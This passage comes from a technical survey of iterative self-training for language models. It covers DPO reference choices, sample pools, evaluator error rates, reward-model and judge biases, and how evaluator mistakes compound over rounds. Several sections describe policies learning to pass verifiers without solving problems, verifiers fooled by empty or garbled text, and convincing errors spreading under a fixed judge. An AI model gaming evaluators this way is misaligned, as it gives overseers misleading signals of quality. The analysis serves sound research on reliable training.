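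The added term made a large difference. After one round on GSM8K, DPO alone reached 61.8% and imitation of the winners 65.2%, compared with 73.1% for the combined loss. On MATH, DPO alone didn't improve the model at all. The researchers also tracked log-probabilities during training on GSM8K, and the curves resemble the shared-weight example. Imitation raised the rejected solutions along with the selected ones, and DPO alone lowered the selected ones. The combined loss raised the selected solutions and lowered the rejected ones. (Positive examples alone also failed to help in an experiment with a self-judging model, which a later section describes.)

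Repeating the procedure helped more than adding data. One round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds. But the gains shrank quickly, and Pang and colleagues suspect the fixed set of problems limits them.

On a question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so the ARC training data probably contained many lucky answers. Pang and colleagues consider the method robust to this because accuracy still rose. The rise does suggest that the model learned something useful despite the lucky answers. But the test scores only the final answer, as the training check did, so it can't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

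More recent evidence also suggests that imitation captures only part of the gain available from online reinforcement learning. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared imitation with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to the others for its prompt and so learns from failures too. Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 73 counting problems that it could sometimes solve. Its test accuracy was 67.3% before training, 66.9% after one round of imitation, 70.1% after three rounds and 77.8% after GRPO. Going from one round to three closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between one round and GRPO. The remaining gap could come from learning from failures or from sampling more often, since GRPO drew responses from an updated model at each of 300 steps. The experiment covers one synthetic task, with three runs per method.

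### Restarting or continuing

After each round, developers can continue training the latest policy or restart from an earlier model. Restarting takes more training because the model must relearn everything from the current data. It removes mistakes that earlier updates left in the weights, but not those in the new responses, which the latest policy wrote. If that policy often uses the lucky addition and the evaluator accepts it, the restarted model will learn it again. Continuing keeps past improvements without having to relearn them, but it also keeps past mistakes, even after the responses that caused them have left the data. Zeng and colleagues also describe a version that carries over the optimiser's internal state and learning-rate schedule, which makes successive rounds more like a single training run.

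Experiments have given conflicting results on whether to reset the model each round or continue training the previous round's model. *AdaSTaR* (2025) reports that STaR performs consistently worse when it resets the model each round. But on writing tasks, *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that training from an already fine-tuned model reached 96% of the performance of training from the base model. *LLM2LLM* (2024), an earlier method for expanding small datasets in rounds, gained up to 9% in accuracy from restarting, which the paper attributes to less overfitting. The best choice may therefore depend on how much data each round has.

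These comparisons measure performance, not how evaluator mistakes spread. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) comes closer by tracking whether a persona's traits intensify over repeated cycles of DPO. The preferred responses came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, neither of the two traits tested, one of them misanthropy, grew stronger. But no evaluator in that experiment favoured the traits, and one that did might still strengthen them. A later section reports the measured effect of restarting in iterated RLHF, where a reward model scores the responses.

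### Resetting or keeping the DPO reference

A loop that uses DPO must also choose a reference policy for each round. If developers keep π₀ as the reference and the scores don't change, DPO's ideal policy, the reference reweighted by exp(r/β), is the same in every round. If they use the latest policy instead, each round applies that factor again, and with perfect tuning

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

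More rounds therefore act like a weaker KL penalty, as in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied, and the effect of the evaluator's mistakes grows with each round. Suppose the evaluator scores a bad response 0.1 too high and β is 0.1. If the reference stays fixed, the mistake multiplies the response's odds relative to a correctly scored one by 2.7, however many rounds follow. If the reference is reset to the current policy each round, the factor is 20 after three rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar problem with noisy preference labels: a policy trained on them carries its bias into the next round when it becomes the reference.

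Keeping the old reference causes a different problem, because DPO gives less weight to a pair as the policy's margin over the reference grows. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) points out that this can stall training on later, harder pairs, whose winners may be extremely improbable under the original model. With β at 0.1, a pair's weight in the gradient falls from 50% to 0.7% once training has raised the winner's log-probability 50 nats above the reference's and left the loser's unchanged. This happens even if the winner is still improbable under the policy.

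*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found a large advantage in practice for updating the reference each round, although the variety of the model's samples fell rapidly. However, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that training can oscillate indefinitely when the reference and the samples both follow the current policy and preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

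### Old samples and human data

Training only on new samples, as Pang and colleagues did, removes old mistakes from the data once the policy stops making them, but it also discards good solutions that the policy may not find again. A pool of old and new samples keeps both the mistakes and the good solutions. *Building Math Agents* used such a mixture by default and reached 51.2% on MATH, compared with 49.5% when it sampled only from the current policy.

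*EvolveSearch* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching the web. Each round fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on responses from a pool, then runs reinforcement learning on 8,000 new questions. Responses that follow the required format and that a judge accepts can join the pool, and the 2,000 with the most tool calls form the next fine-tuning set. Restarting removes old mistakes from the weights, but a wrong answer that the judge accepted can stay in the pool and be used to train every later model. Accuracy on the main question sets rose from 74.2% to 76.2% over three rounds, while with reinforcement learning alone on the same questions it fell from 74.5% to 73.8%. A judge also marked the test answers, so some of the gain could come from learning what judges accept.

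Pooling doesn't necessarily add much data. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained an agent that can speak while it is still reasoning, and kept only the attempts that passed a set of automatic checks. In the first round, 221 of 1,320 attempts passed. The second round's pool had twice as many attempts, but only 291 passed. The agent had also started saying its private reasoning aloud. The checks removed 34% of its new attempts for this, while a broader detector flagged 61%, so the training data probably still contained examples of it.

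Human-written data doesn't depend on the evaluator, so it can reduce the effect of the evaluator's mistakes, but people have to write it. Samples from earlier rounds can be reused without any computation to generate them again, and Meta's developers resumed using them for Llama 2, as a later section explains.

### Reusing prompts or adding harder ones

Reusing the same prompts saves the work of collecting new ones and writing their answer keys. But if a key is wrong, every round trains the policy towards the same wrong answer. Old prompts also become less useful as the policy improves. In the ARC experiment, the number of training pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the policy no longer gave any wrong answers to many of the questions. Lambert warns that reusing every prompt from the initial fine-tuning can cause some overfitting.

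*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) avoided this by splitting a large collection of mathematics problems into rounds of around 160,000. For programming, it mixed new prompts with the original ones. Another option is to drop prompts that no longer improve the model much. *ReST-RL* removes those whose responses all receive similar scores, which suits the online algorithm it uses. The same filter didn't help imitation in Chaudhry's experiment, where a model trained on all 100 mixed-difficulty prompts scored 2.7 points higher than one trained on the 73 left after filtering. That difference is close to the variation Chaudhry saw when repeating an evaluation on another machine.

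Harder prompts give the policy more to learn, but a larger share of the responses accepted for them are wrong. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones. If the policy solves 80% of the problems, about 3% of the accepted responses are wrong. If it solves only 10%, half are wrong. Hard prompts also supply few of the accepted responses. In Chaudhry's mixed set, they made up a third of the prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted responses.

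STaR gets more data from hard prompts by revealing the answer to the model. The STaR baseline in *Minerva* (2026), a study of models for analysing cyber threats, still does this. An exact check is especially weak here because the model can copy the revealed answer, whatever reasoning comes before it.

### Four rounds at ByteDance

ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a commercial model that combines several of these choices. Seed1.5-VL answers questions about images and video, and can reason at length first. Its developers fine-tuned a model on a small set of low-quality examples of long reasoning, then improved it with reinforcement learning. They gave the improved model additional hard prompts and collected the responses that passed the verifiers, which are mostly exact checks. They added these responses to the fine-tuning data for the next model, then began reinforcement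 learning again from that model. They ran four such rounds and report consistent improvements, but their account of the loop doesn't include scores by round.

They took several steps to reduce false positives. For science and mathematics problems, they removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so the model couldn't pass by guessing a letter. They also sampled 16 responses per question and dropped questions that the fine-tuned model never solved or solved more than 75% of the time. A question that the model never solves may have a wrong answer key. They used hand-written text patterns to remove responses with faults such as endless repetition and overthinking.

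The same verifiers supply the reward during reinforcement learning and select the responses for the next fine-tuning set, so if the model learns to pass a verifier without solving the problem, the selection step will probably accept those responses too. The text patterns catch only faults that the developers have noticed and can describe as patterns. The verifiers and the reward model score only the final solution, but fine-tuning on long reasoning also teaches the model to imitate the steps before it. A faulty step that happens to lead to a correct solution could therefore pass through all four rounds.

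*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar feedback loop, in which successful responses from preliminary reinforcement learning runs enter the fine-tuning data. For its general instruction data, ByteDance Seed also had people review model-written responses and correct the errors they found, a check that doesn't depend on its verifiers.

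## Evaluators and their errors

Every evaluator accepts some bad responses and rejects some good ones. The share of accepted responses that are bad depends on both the evaluator and the policy's accuracy, as the example of harder prompts in the previous section showed.

### From error rates to training data

Let a be the policy's accuracy, the share of its responses that are correct. The evaluator's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. Of all the responses, then, a·TPR are correct and accepted, while (1 − a)·FPR are wrong and accepted. Dividing the correct accepted responses by all the accepted ones gives

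$$\text{share of accepted responses that are correct} = \frac{a\cdot\text{TPR}}{a\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

A lenient judge might have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.7. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the judge accepts 180 correct responses and 560 wrong ones out of every 1,000, so 24% of the training data is correct. If the policy is right 80% of the time, the judge accepts 720 correct responses and 140 wrong ones, so 84% of the data is correct. If half of the prompts are at each level of accuracy, the harder half produces 80% of the wrong responses that the judge accepts.

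In both cases, filtering improves on the policy's accuracy by only about four percentage points. Selection multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong responses by TPR/FPR, which here is 1.29. If the two rates are equal, TPR/FPR is 1 and the evaluator discards data without improving accuracy. Lowering the FPR to 0.1 raises TPR/FPR to 9, and 69% of the weak policy's accepted responses are then correct.

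Published tests often report precision and recall instead. Recall is another name for the TPR. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, which is what the formula calculates, so it changes with the policy. Precision measured on a strong model's responses may be much higher than precision on a weaker model's responses.

### Exact checks

Most of the work in an exact check is preparing the answer keys, rules and tests, and checking each additional response adds little. In mathematics, the checker applies hand-written rules to determine whether a final answer is equivalent to the one in the key.

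Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on problems from four mathematical training sets. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each final answer matched the key, and its judgments agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on a harder set. They rejected correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger models, and on general science questions one checker accepted only 47% of correct answers. A rule may fail to recognise "180 minutes" as "3 hours", for example. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such misses to ordinary words in either the response or the key.

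A checker with high precision in a test can still let many incorrect responses into the training data on harder prompts. Suppose the policy is right 80% of the time in the test, and the checker accepts 86% of correct responses. A precision of 99% then means that the checker also accepts about 3.5% of incorrect responses. On problems the policy solves only 10% of the time, the same acceptance rates give a precision of 73%.

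To recover correct answers that the rules had rejected, Huang and colleagues used a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck every rejected response. In online reinforcement learning, this raised the policy's average test accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by 25.7%.

Tests for code tend to err in the other direction, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. In an experiment with a deliberately weak set of tests, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that false positives made up 8.82% of the rewarded attempts. However, an audit of 2,821 false positives confirmed that the code was wrong in only 48% of them, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. Other cases included adequate code that a defective stricter test rejected, test inputs that broke the task's rules, and timeouts. If the audited share holds for the whole run, about 4% of the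 rewarded programs were wrong. An evaluator's estimated error rate therefore depends on the accuracy of the reference used to check it.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model answers a multiple-choice question about two pairs of magnets. The model states that one pair attracts, although the picture shows two south poles facing each other, and still chooses the correct option. A check on only the final answer accepts this response.

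Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the developers mean by true quality. In the pencils example, the check accepted both sound responses and one of the two unsound ones, the lucky addition. Its TPR is 1 either way, but its FPR is 0 if the developers care only about answers and 0.5 if they want sound reasoning.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) groups flawed solutions with correct final answers by how they reach those answers. In some, the error doesn't affect the answer, as when a solution finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the problem asks for |x|. Others apply an algebraic step without checking that its conditions hold, or use an unsound method that happens to produce the right number. In a "miracle step", the correct value appears after confused working that doesn't lead to it.

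Flawed solutions probably differ in how much harm they do as training examples. A solution with a harmless sign error still uses a mostly sound method. Training on a miracle step teaches the model to write down a value it hasn't derived, which will seldom work on a new problem.

Developers can ask a judge to check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) prompts the judge to find the earliest flawed step and to mark the reasoning as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, even when the answer is right. Skipped steps count as flaws, so a brief but sound solution may fail. Such a judge can lower the FPR for unsound reasoning, but it may also lower the TPR, and its mistakes affect which responses are selected.

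### Reward models

A reward model scores a response without generating text, so it uses less computation than a judge of the same size. But it must be trained on preference labels, and if the preferred responses tend to be longer or more confident, the model can learn to reward length or confidence instead of quality.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of which ranked at or near the top of a public benchmark. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong solution, a correct solution of similar length and a correct solution almost three times as long. The extra length shouldn't change how often a reward model prefers the correct solution to the wrong one. The oldest model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually preferred the correct solution when it was long. Several newer models had the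 opposite bias and preferred the wrong solution more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

The reward models also penalised uncertainty. When a correct answer began with an admission that the writer wasn't entirely sure, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. In another test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer to a question whose answers the reward model otherwise ranked correctly. The five models then preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

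Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining the models. They took the average difference between a model's internal representations of long and short responses and removed that direction before the model calculated its score. This reduced the length bias, and the same technique reduced the penalty for uncertainty. It couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with correct ones. When they used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length can't have caused many of the selection mistakes in that setting.

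### Judges

A judge model has to generate its verdict, and often an explanation too. In one test from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 used about 515 tokens to grade a summary, 397 of them in the prompt. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised the total to 606. Pang and colleagues' loop sampled 30 solutions to each of 7,500 problems. At 515 tokens per response, judging that many solutions would take about 116 million tokens per round.

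A judge can recognise correct answers that fixed rules miss, but it can also accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based check with a judge on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to 500 problems. The check accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones, including 0.028672 where the key had the equivalent fraction 448/15625. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a response with an empty answer box.

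Those counts don't give the judge's TPR and FPR unless we also know how many answers were correct. At least 81 were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and the judge's FPR was at least 40%. If half the answers had been correct, the judge would have accepted 68% of the correct ones and 67% of the wrong ones, making its selection almost useless.

A judge may have to rank several responses to the same prompt, as well as accept or reject individual ones. Good overall agreement with reference scores doesn't show that it can rank them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, and a judge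 can match it by giving lower scores to all responses on prompts that every model answers poorly. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

Ties were a large part of the problem, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. If four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, a random choice among them has an expected quality of 0.74. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two responses directly, the tie rate fell from 60% to 4%, and GPT-5 achieved 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. Some easy pairs in the sample raised these results, and the benefit was less consistent in stricter tests with four responses. Comparing every pair also takes more calls, with six needed for four responses and 435 for 30.

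Most of these responses came from different models or different instructions. A loop draws all its responses from one policy, so they may be more alike and harder to rank.

### Surrogate judges

Asking people or a strong model to evaluate every response can cost too much. Developers can instead pay for evaluations of a small sample and train another model to predict the rest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-2-7B in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*. They fine-tuned the model on a small set of human-written conversations, then had it write four responses to each of 16,800 prompts. They sent a few hundred to a few thousand of these responses to GPT, which gave each a score from 0 to 5 and a written justification.

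The researchers fine-tuned another copy of Llama-2-7B on GPT's verdicts to make the surrogate. The surrogate scored each remaining response three times, and they averaged the scores. The responses with the highest and lowest averages for each prompt formed a DPO pair, which gave about 15,000 pairs for one round of tuning.

The simplest way to choose which responses GPT should label is at random, but this can spend the budget on many similar cases. Chen and colleagues also tried k-center selection, which chooses a set S of k examples so that every example in the pool is close to a chosen one:

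$$\min_{|S|=k}\;\max_i\;\min_{j\in S}\;\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert.$$

Here f(x) is a list of numbers, taken from inside a language model, that represents the text. Finding the best set takes too much computation, so a greedy procedure finds an approximate one. One version measured distances between prompts, and the other measured distances between prompts with their responses. The version that included responses worked better with few labels, and the prompt-only version worked better with more.

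The table shows the change after tuning, in percentage points. Before tuning, the model scored 3.15% on AlpacaEval 2, which measures win rate in open-ended chat. It scored 43.11% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Responses labelled by GPT | AlpacaEval 2, random | AlpacaEval 2, k-center on prompts | MMLU, random | MMLU, k-center on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
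| 400 | +0.61 | +0.70 | −0.83 | −0.90 |
| 1,200 | +1.42 | +0.85 | +0.62 | +0.79 |
| 1,700 | +1.18 | +1.33 | +1.00 | +1.26 |
| 4,800 | +0.86 | +0.82 | +1.20 | +1.54 |

Each figure is an average of nine runs, which typically varied by about half a point, so the advantage of k-center selection is uncertain. The evidence for using a surrogate at all is stronger. Training the model directly on about 1,700 GPT verdicts improved it by less than 0.1 points, while training a surrogate on those verdicts and using it to label the other responses improved the model by over a point on both tests.

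Labeling the policy's own responses also helped. When the researchers instead labeled the human-written conversations, most of the scores were high, so the surrogate had few bad responses to learn from. With that surrogate, the gain on the same MMLU test was only 0.02 points.

On AlpacaEval 2, the gain shrank between 1,700 and 4,800 labels, although the surrogate became better at predicting GPT's verdicts. Chen and colleagues suspect that a noisier surrogate protects against overoptimisation. The fall is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may be chance. But better prediction of GPT need not mean better measurement of quality, because a surrogate's error has two parts:

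$$r_{\text{surrogate}} - q = \underbrace{(r_{\text{surrogate}} - r_{\text{target}})}_{\text{error against its target}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{target}} - q)}_{\text{the target's own error}}.$$

Developers can measure how well a surrogate predicts its target evaluator by collecting more of the target's verdicts and comparing, but they can't detect the target's own errors this way. If GPT overrates long responses, a surrogate that predicts GPT perfectly will overrate them too.

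The two errors can add up or cancel. Suppose each verdict is either "good" or "bad", the target is right 80% of the time, and the surrogate agrees with it 90% of the time. If the disagreements are unrelated to the target's mistakes, the surrogate is right 74% of the time. If they all occur where the target is right, the surrogate is right 70% of the time, and if they all occur where the target is wrong, 90%.

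### Random and systematic error

Two evaluators with the same error rate can affect the policy differently. Random errors either fall on unrelated responses or change when the evaluator scores the same response again. The policy still trains on the bad responses they let through, but these are a representative sample of the policy's mistakes. Systematic errors favour a particular kind of response, and tuning makes that kind more common. Averaging repeated scores reduces errors that vary between scorings but not systematic ones. Combining different evaluators, which a later section covers, helps only if their errors differ.

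Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured twelve biases in 18 judges and reward models. They started with pairs of responses that people had ranked. To test style biases, they had another model rewrite both responses so that the worse one had an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as greater length or a more confident tone. To test position bias, they swapped the order of the responses. The table gives the percentage of originally correct choices that became wrong after these changes. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better.

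| Evaluator | Accuracy before the change (%) | Became wrong: length (%) | Became wrong: position (%) | Became wrong: all biases tested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 41.2 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 30.5 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0 | 15.5 | – | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1 | 38.2 | – | 23.3 |

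The two reward models at the bottom were equally accurate at first, but the changes misled the Llama model twice as often as the Skywork model.

Some of an evaluator's choices would change after any rewording, even without a bias. The number that change from wrong to right helps to show how many. The alterations turned 1,087 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, a clear sign of systematic error. For the Skywork model the counts were 288 and 243, so much of its 11.4% may be ordinary instability.

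Developers can deal with position bias in a judge by asking it to compare each pair in both orders and dropping pairs with conflicting verdicts. This doubles the number of comparisons. A reward model scores one response at a time, but the order of options within a text can still affect the score. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer to different places in a list, the results of all five reward models varied, by between 2% and 28%.

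Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it or a related model wrote. It could matter a great deal when the evaluator and the policy share a base model. Fein and colleagues measured a related effect by calculating how probable each response was under one language model compared with several others, then correlating this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some individual models had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative, so resembling a particular model's style can go with a higher or a lower score. The test didn't hold quality constant, so part of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality. A later section looks at how such biases grow when a model trains on its own judgments.

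A loop may also score the same response more than once, for example when it keeps a pool of old samples or lets the model revise a response that failed. If the judge's prompt includes the old score, the new score may depend on it. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight judges grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score that the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

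Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt included an earlier score and an attempt number. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, the presence of this information mattered much more than the earlier score's exact value. Because the score and attempt number were added together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the score. In a loop, an effect like this would lower the TPR for good responses that had failed before.

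Another experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues suggests that accepted mistakes could persist too, although they didn't test the effect of high earlier scores. They gave GPT-4.1 messages that another model had misclassified in a compliance system. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when the prompt omitted the earlier wrong label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. Telling the judge to ignore earlier verdicts kept its accuracy steady on messages whose original labels were correct, but didn't help in the grading test. The simplest remedy is to leave the old score out of the prompt.

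### Benchmark accuracy and selected responses

A benchmark tests an evaluator on a fixed set of responses, but training uses the responses that the evaluator scored highest, which include a disproportionate number that it overrated. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. This evaluator ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and its errors average zero. But responses that score three points above the mean are, on average, only 1.5 points above the mean in quality, and error accounts for the rest.

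In that example, choosing higher-scored responses still improves quality. A rare but severe evaluator mistake can be worse, and a benchmark can easily miss it. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a fault that makes the evaluator give it the highest possible score. A benchmark of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no such response. Under ideal tuning, three rounds of best of 4 are equivalent to best of 64, which selects a faulty response for 6.2% of prompts.

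Experiments have also found that a judge that is more accurate on a benchmark can be less useful in training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to recognise correct answers among those that the rules had rejected. Its precision was 0.73 and its recall 0.62, compared with 0.68 and 0.49 for the general-purpose model they had used before. But when it rechecked rejected answers during reinforcement learning, the policy reached 55.6%, compared with 57.3% with the general-purpose model. In separate tests, empty characters and garbled text easily fooled every verifier that wrote out its reasoning. An ordinary benchmark is unlikely to contain such answers, but a policy can learn to produce them if they earn high scores.

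In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched for such weaknesses automatically. A stronger model rewrote wrong responses to make them more attractive, and the judge chose between these and the correct ones. The stronger model then studied the judge's explanations for its mistakes and proposed further biases to try. Across seven judges, the average error rate on JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers, rose by 6.9 percentage points. Mathematics had the lowest error rate before the rewriting and the largest increase, 11.1 points. These increases are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only the biases that raised a judge's error rate on JudgeBench and then reported the average increase on the same test. They also used this method to build a harder version of JudgeBench, which they checked by hand. Four of the five strong judges tested on it did no better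 than guessing.

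## How errors compound under a fixed evaluator

Suppose developers run round after round with the same evaluator. The argument that its mistakes will compound has four premises:

1. The evaluator overrates some kind of bad response.
2. Selection favours that kind.
3. Tuning makes it more frequent, so the next round begins with more of it.
4. Nothing outside the loop corrects it.

Where all four hold, the bad kind grows in every round. Each of them can fail, however.

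In a loop that accepts or rejects responses, a kind of error gains on correct responses only if the evaluator overrates it, meaning that it accepts the error at a higher rate than correct responses. In the pencils example, the evaluator always accepts both the lucky addition and the sound method, so neither gains on the other. A judge that accepts 85% of responses with some error and 90% of correct responses makes many mistakes, yet each round still lowers the ratio of that error to correct responses by about 6%. Some evaluators do rate an error above the correct answer. One reward model that Fein and colleagues tested chose the wrong answer 63% of the time when the user had suggested it.

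Selection can only favour responses that the policy produces, but a large loop samples enough of them to include rare errors. Pang and colleagues drew about 225,000 solutions per round on GSM8K, so a fault that appears in one response in 10,000 would have turned up about 22 times in each round.

Tuning usually reproduces the selected responses only in part, which slows the growth of both errors and sound methods. It may also spread errors to other prompts, as when a model learns a persuasive phrasing on one prompt and reuses it elsewhere. Correcting these errors depends on whether training also includes human-written solutions, a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, or new labels for the evaluator.

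### Twenty rounds with one judge

In this example, a policy's responses are 50% correct, 5% convincing but wrong, and 45% plainly wrong. A judge accepts correct responses 90% of the time, convincing errors 95% of the time and plain errors 10% of the time. Its verdicts are random and independent, even when it sees the same response again. If tuning makes the policy match the distribution of accepted responses exactly, each round multiplies each share by its acceptance rate and then rescales the shares to total 100%.

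| After round | Correct (%) | Convincing but wrong (%) | Plainly wrong (%) | Judge's pass rate (%) | Judge's false-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 45.0 | 54.3 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 82.9 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 83.8 | 53.6 |
| 2 | 89.1 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 89.7 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 89.4 | 10.5 | 0.1 | 90.4 | 94.1 |
| 10 | 85.3 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 90.7 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 77.2 | 22.8 | 0.0 | 91.1 | 95.0 |

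The early rounds help a great deal because they remove the plain errors. By the third round almost none are left, and from then on selection only replaces correct responses with convincing errors. The ratio of convincing errors to correct responses grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90 each round, and after 43 rounds the convincing errors outnumber the correct responses. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see an improvement in every round.

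The judge's false-positive rate climbs from 18.5% to 95% even though the judge never changes. The rate is an average over all wrong responses, and a growing share of those that remain are the kind the judge accepts. Accuracy begins to fall when the rate passes 90%, which is the rate at which the judge accepts correct responses. Measuring the judge's error rates before training would therefore not predict the fall.

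Published loops tend to run for three to nine rounds, and with this judge the damage is still small by then. Damage would come sooner with a judge that rejects more correct responses. If the judge accepted only 60% of correct responses and everything else stayed the same, accuracy would peak at 78% after two rounds and drop to 50% after five.

### Verdicts that never vary

Exact checks and reward models with a fixed threshold give a response the same verdict every time.

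Suppose the acceptance rates are the same, but the judge never changes its verdict on a given response, so it always accepts 95% of the convincing errors and always rejects the other 5%. The first round again leaves 82.9% correct responses, 8.8% convincing errors and 8.3% plain errors. As with a perfect check, later rounds have nothing left to remove, so the mixture stops changing and the errors persist without compounding.

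This holds only if the policy repeats the exact responses it trained on, and long responses seldom recur word for word. If tuning teaches the policy how often to use each kind of response, the policy may write new examples of each kind, which the judge has not scored before. If 95% of the new convincing errors and 90% of the new correct responses pass, the shares match the table above exactly, and a fixed verdict on each response gives no protection.

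Real tuning probably falls between these cases. Each plain error that got through the first round has some feature that made the judge accept it, so these errors aren't a random sample. A policy that learns such a feature will write more plain errors that pass, in effect turning them into convincing ones.

### When all wrong responses are alike

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simpler case, in which the evaluator accepts every kind of wrong response equally often and its errors are random. In a select-and-tune loop, accuracy then heads for 100% if TPR/FPR is above 1 and for zero if it is below. Rad and colleagues derived the equivalent for GRPO. If p is the share of wrong responses, then in the simplest version, with one good and one bad kind of response,

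$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{\sigma(p)}\;p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the step size and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything on the right except the difference TPR − FPR has a fixed sign. A noisy evaluator with a positive difference should therefore lead to the same end as a perfect one, only more slowly.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped unit-test verdicts at chosen rates and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

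| TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |

The change is in the predicted direction. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy settings were still well behind, so they can't show whether all of them would eventually have reached the same accuracy.

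The two settings in which the acceptance rates for correct and wrong responses differ by 0.3 would give very different results under imitation. An evaluator that rejects 70% of correct responses and every wrong one leaves only correct responses in the training data, so one round is enough in the ideal calculation. If the evaluator instead accepts all correct responses and 70% of wrong ones, a round would raise accuracy from 12.8% to only 17.3%.

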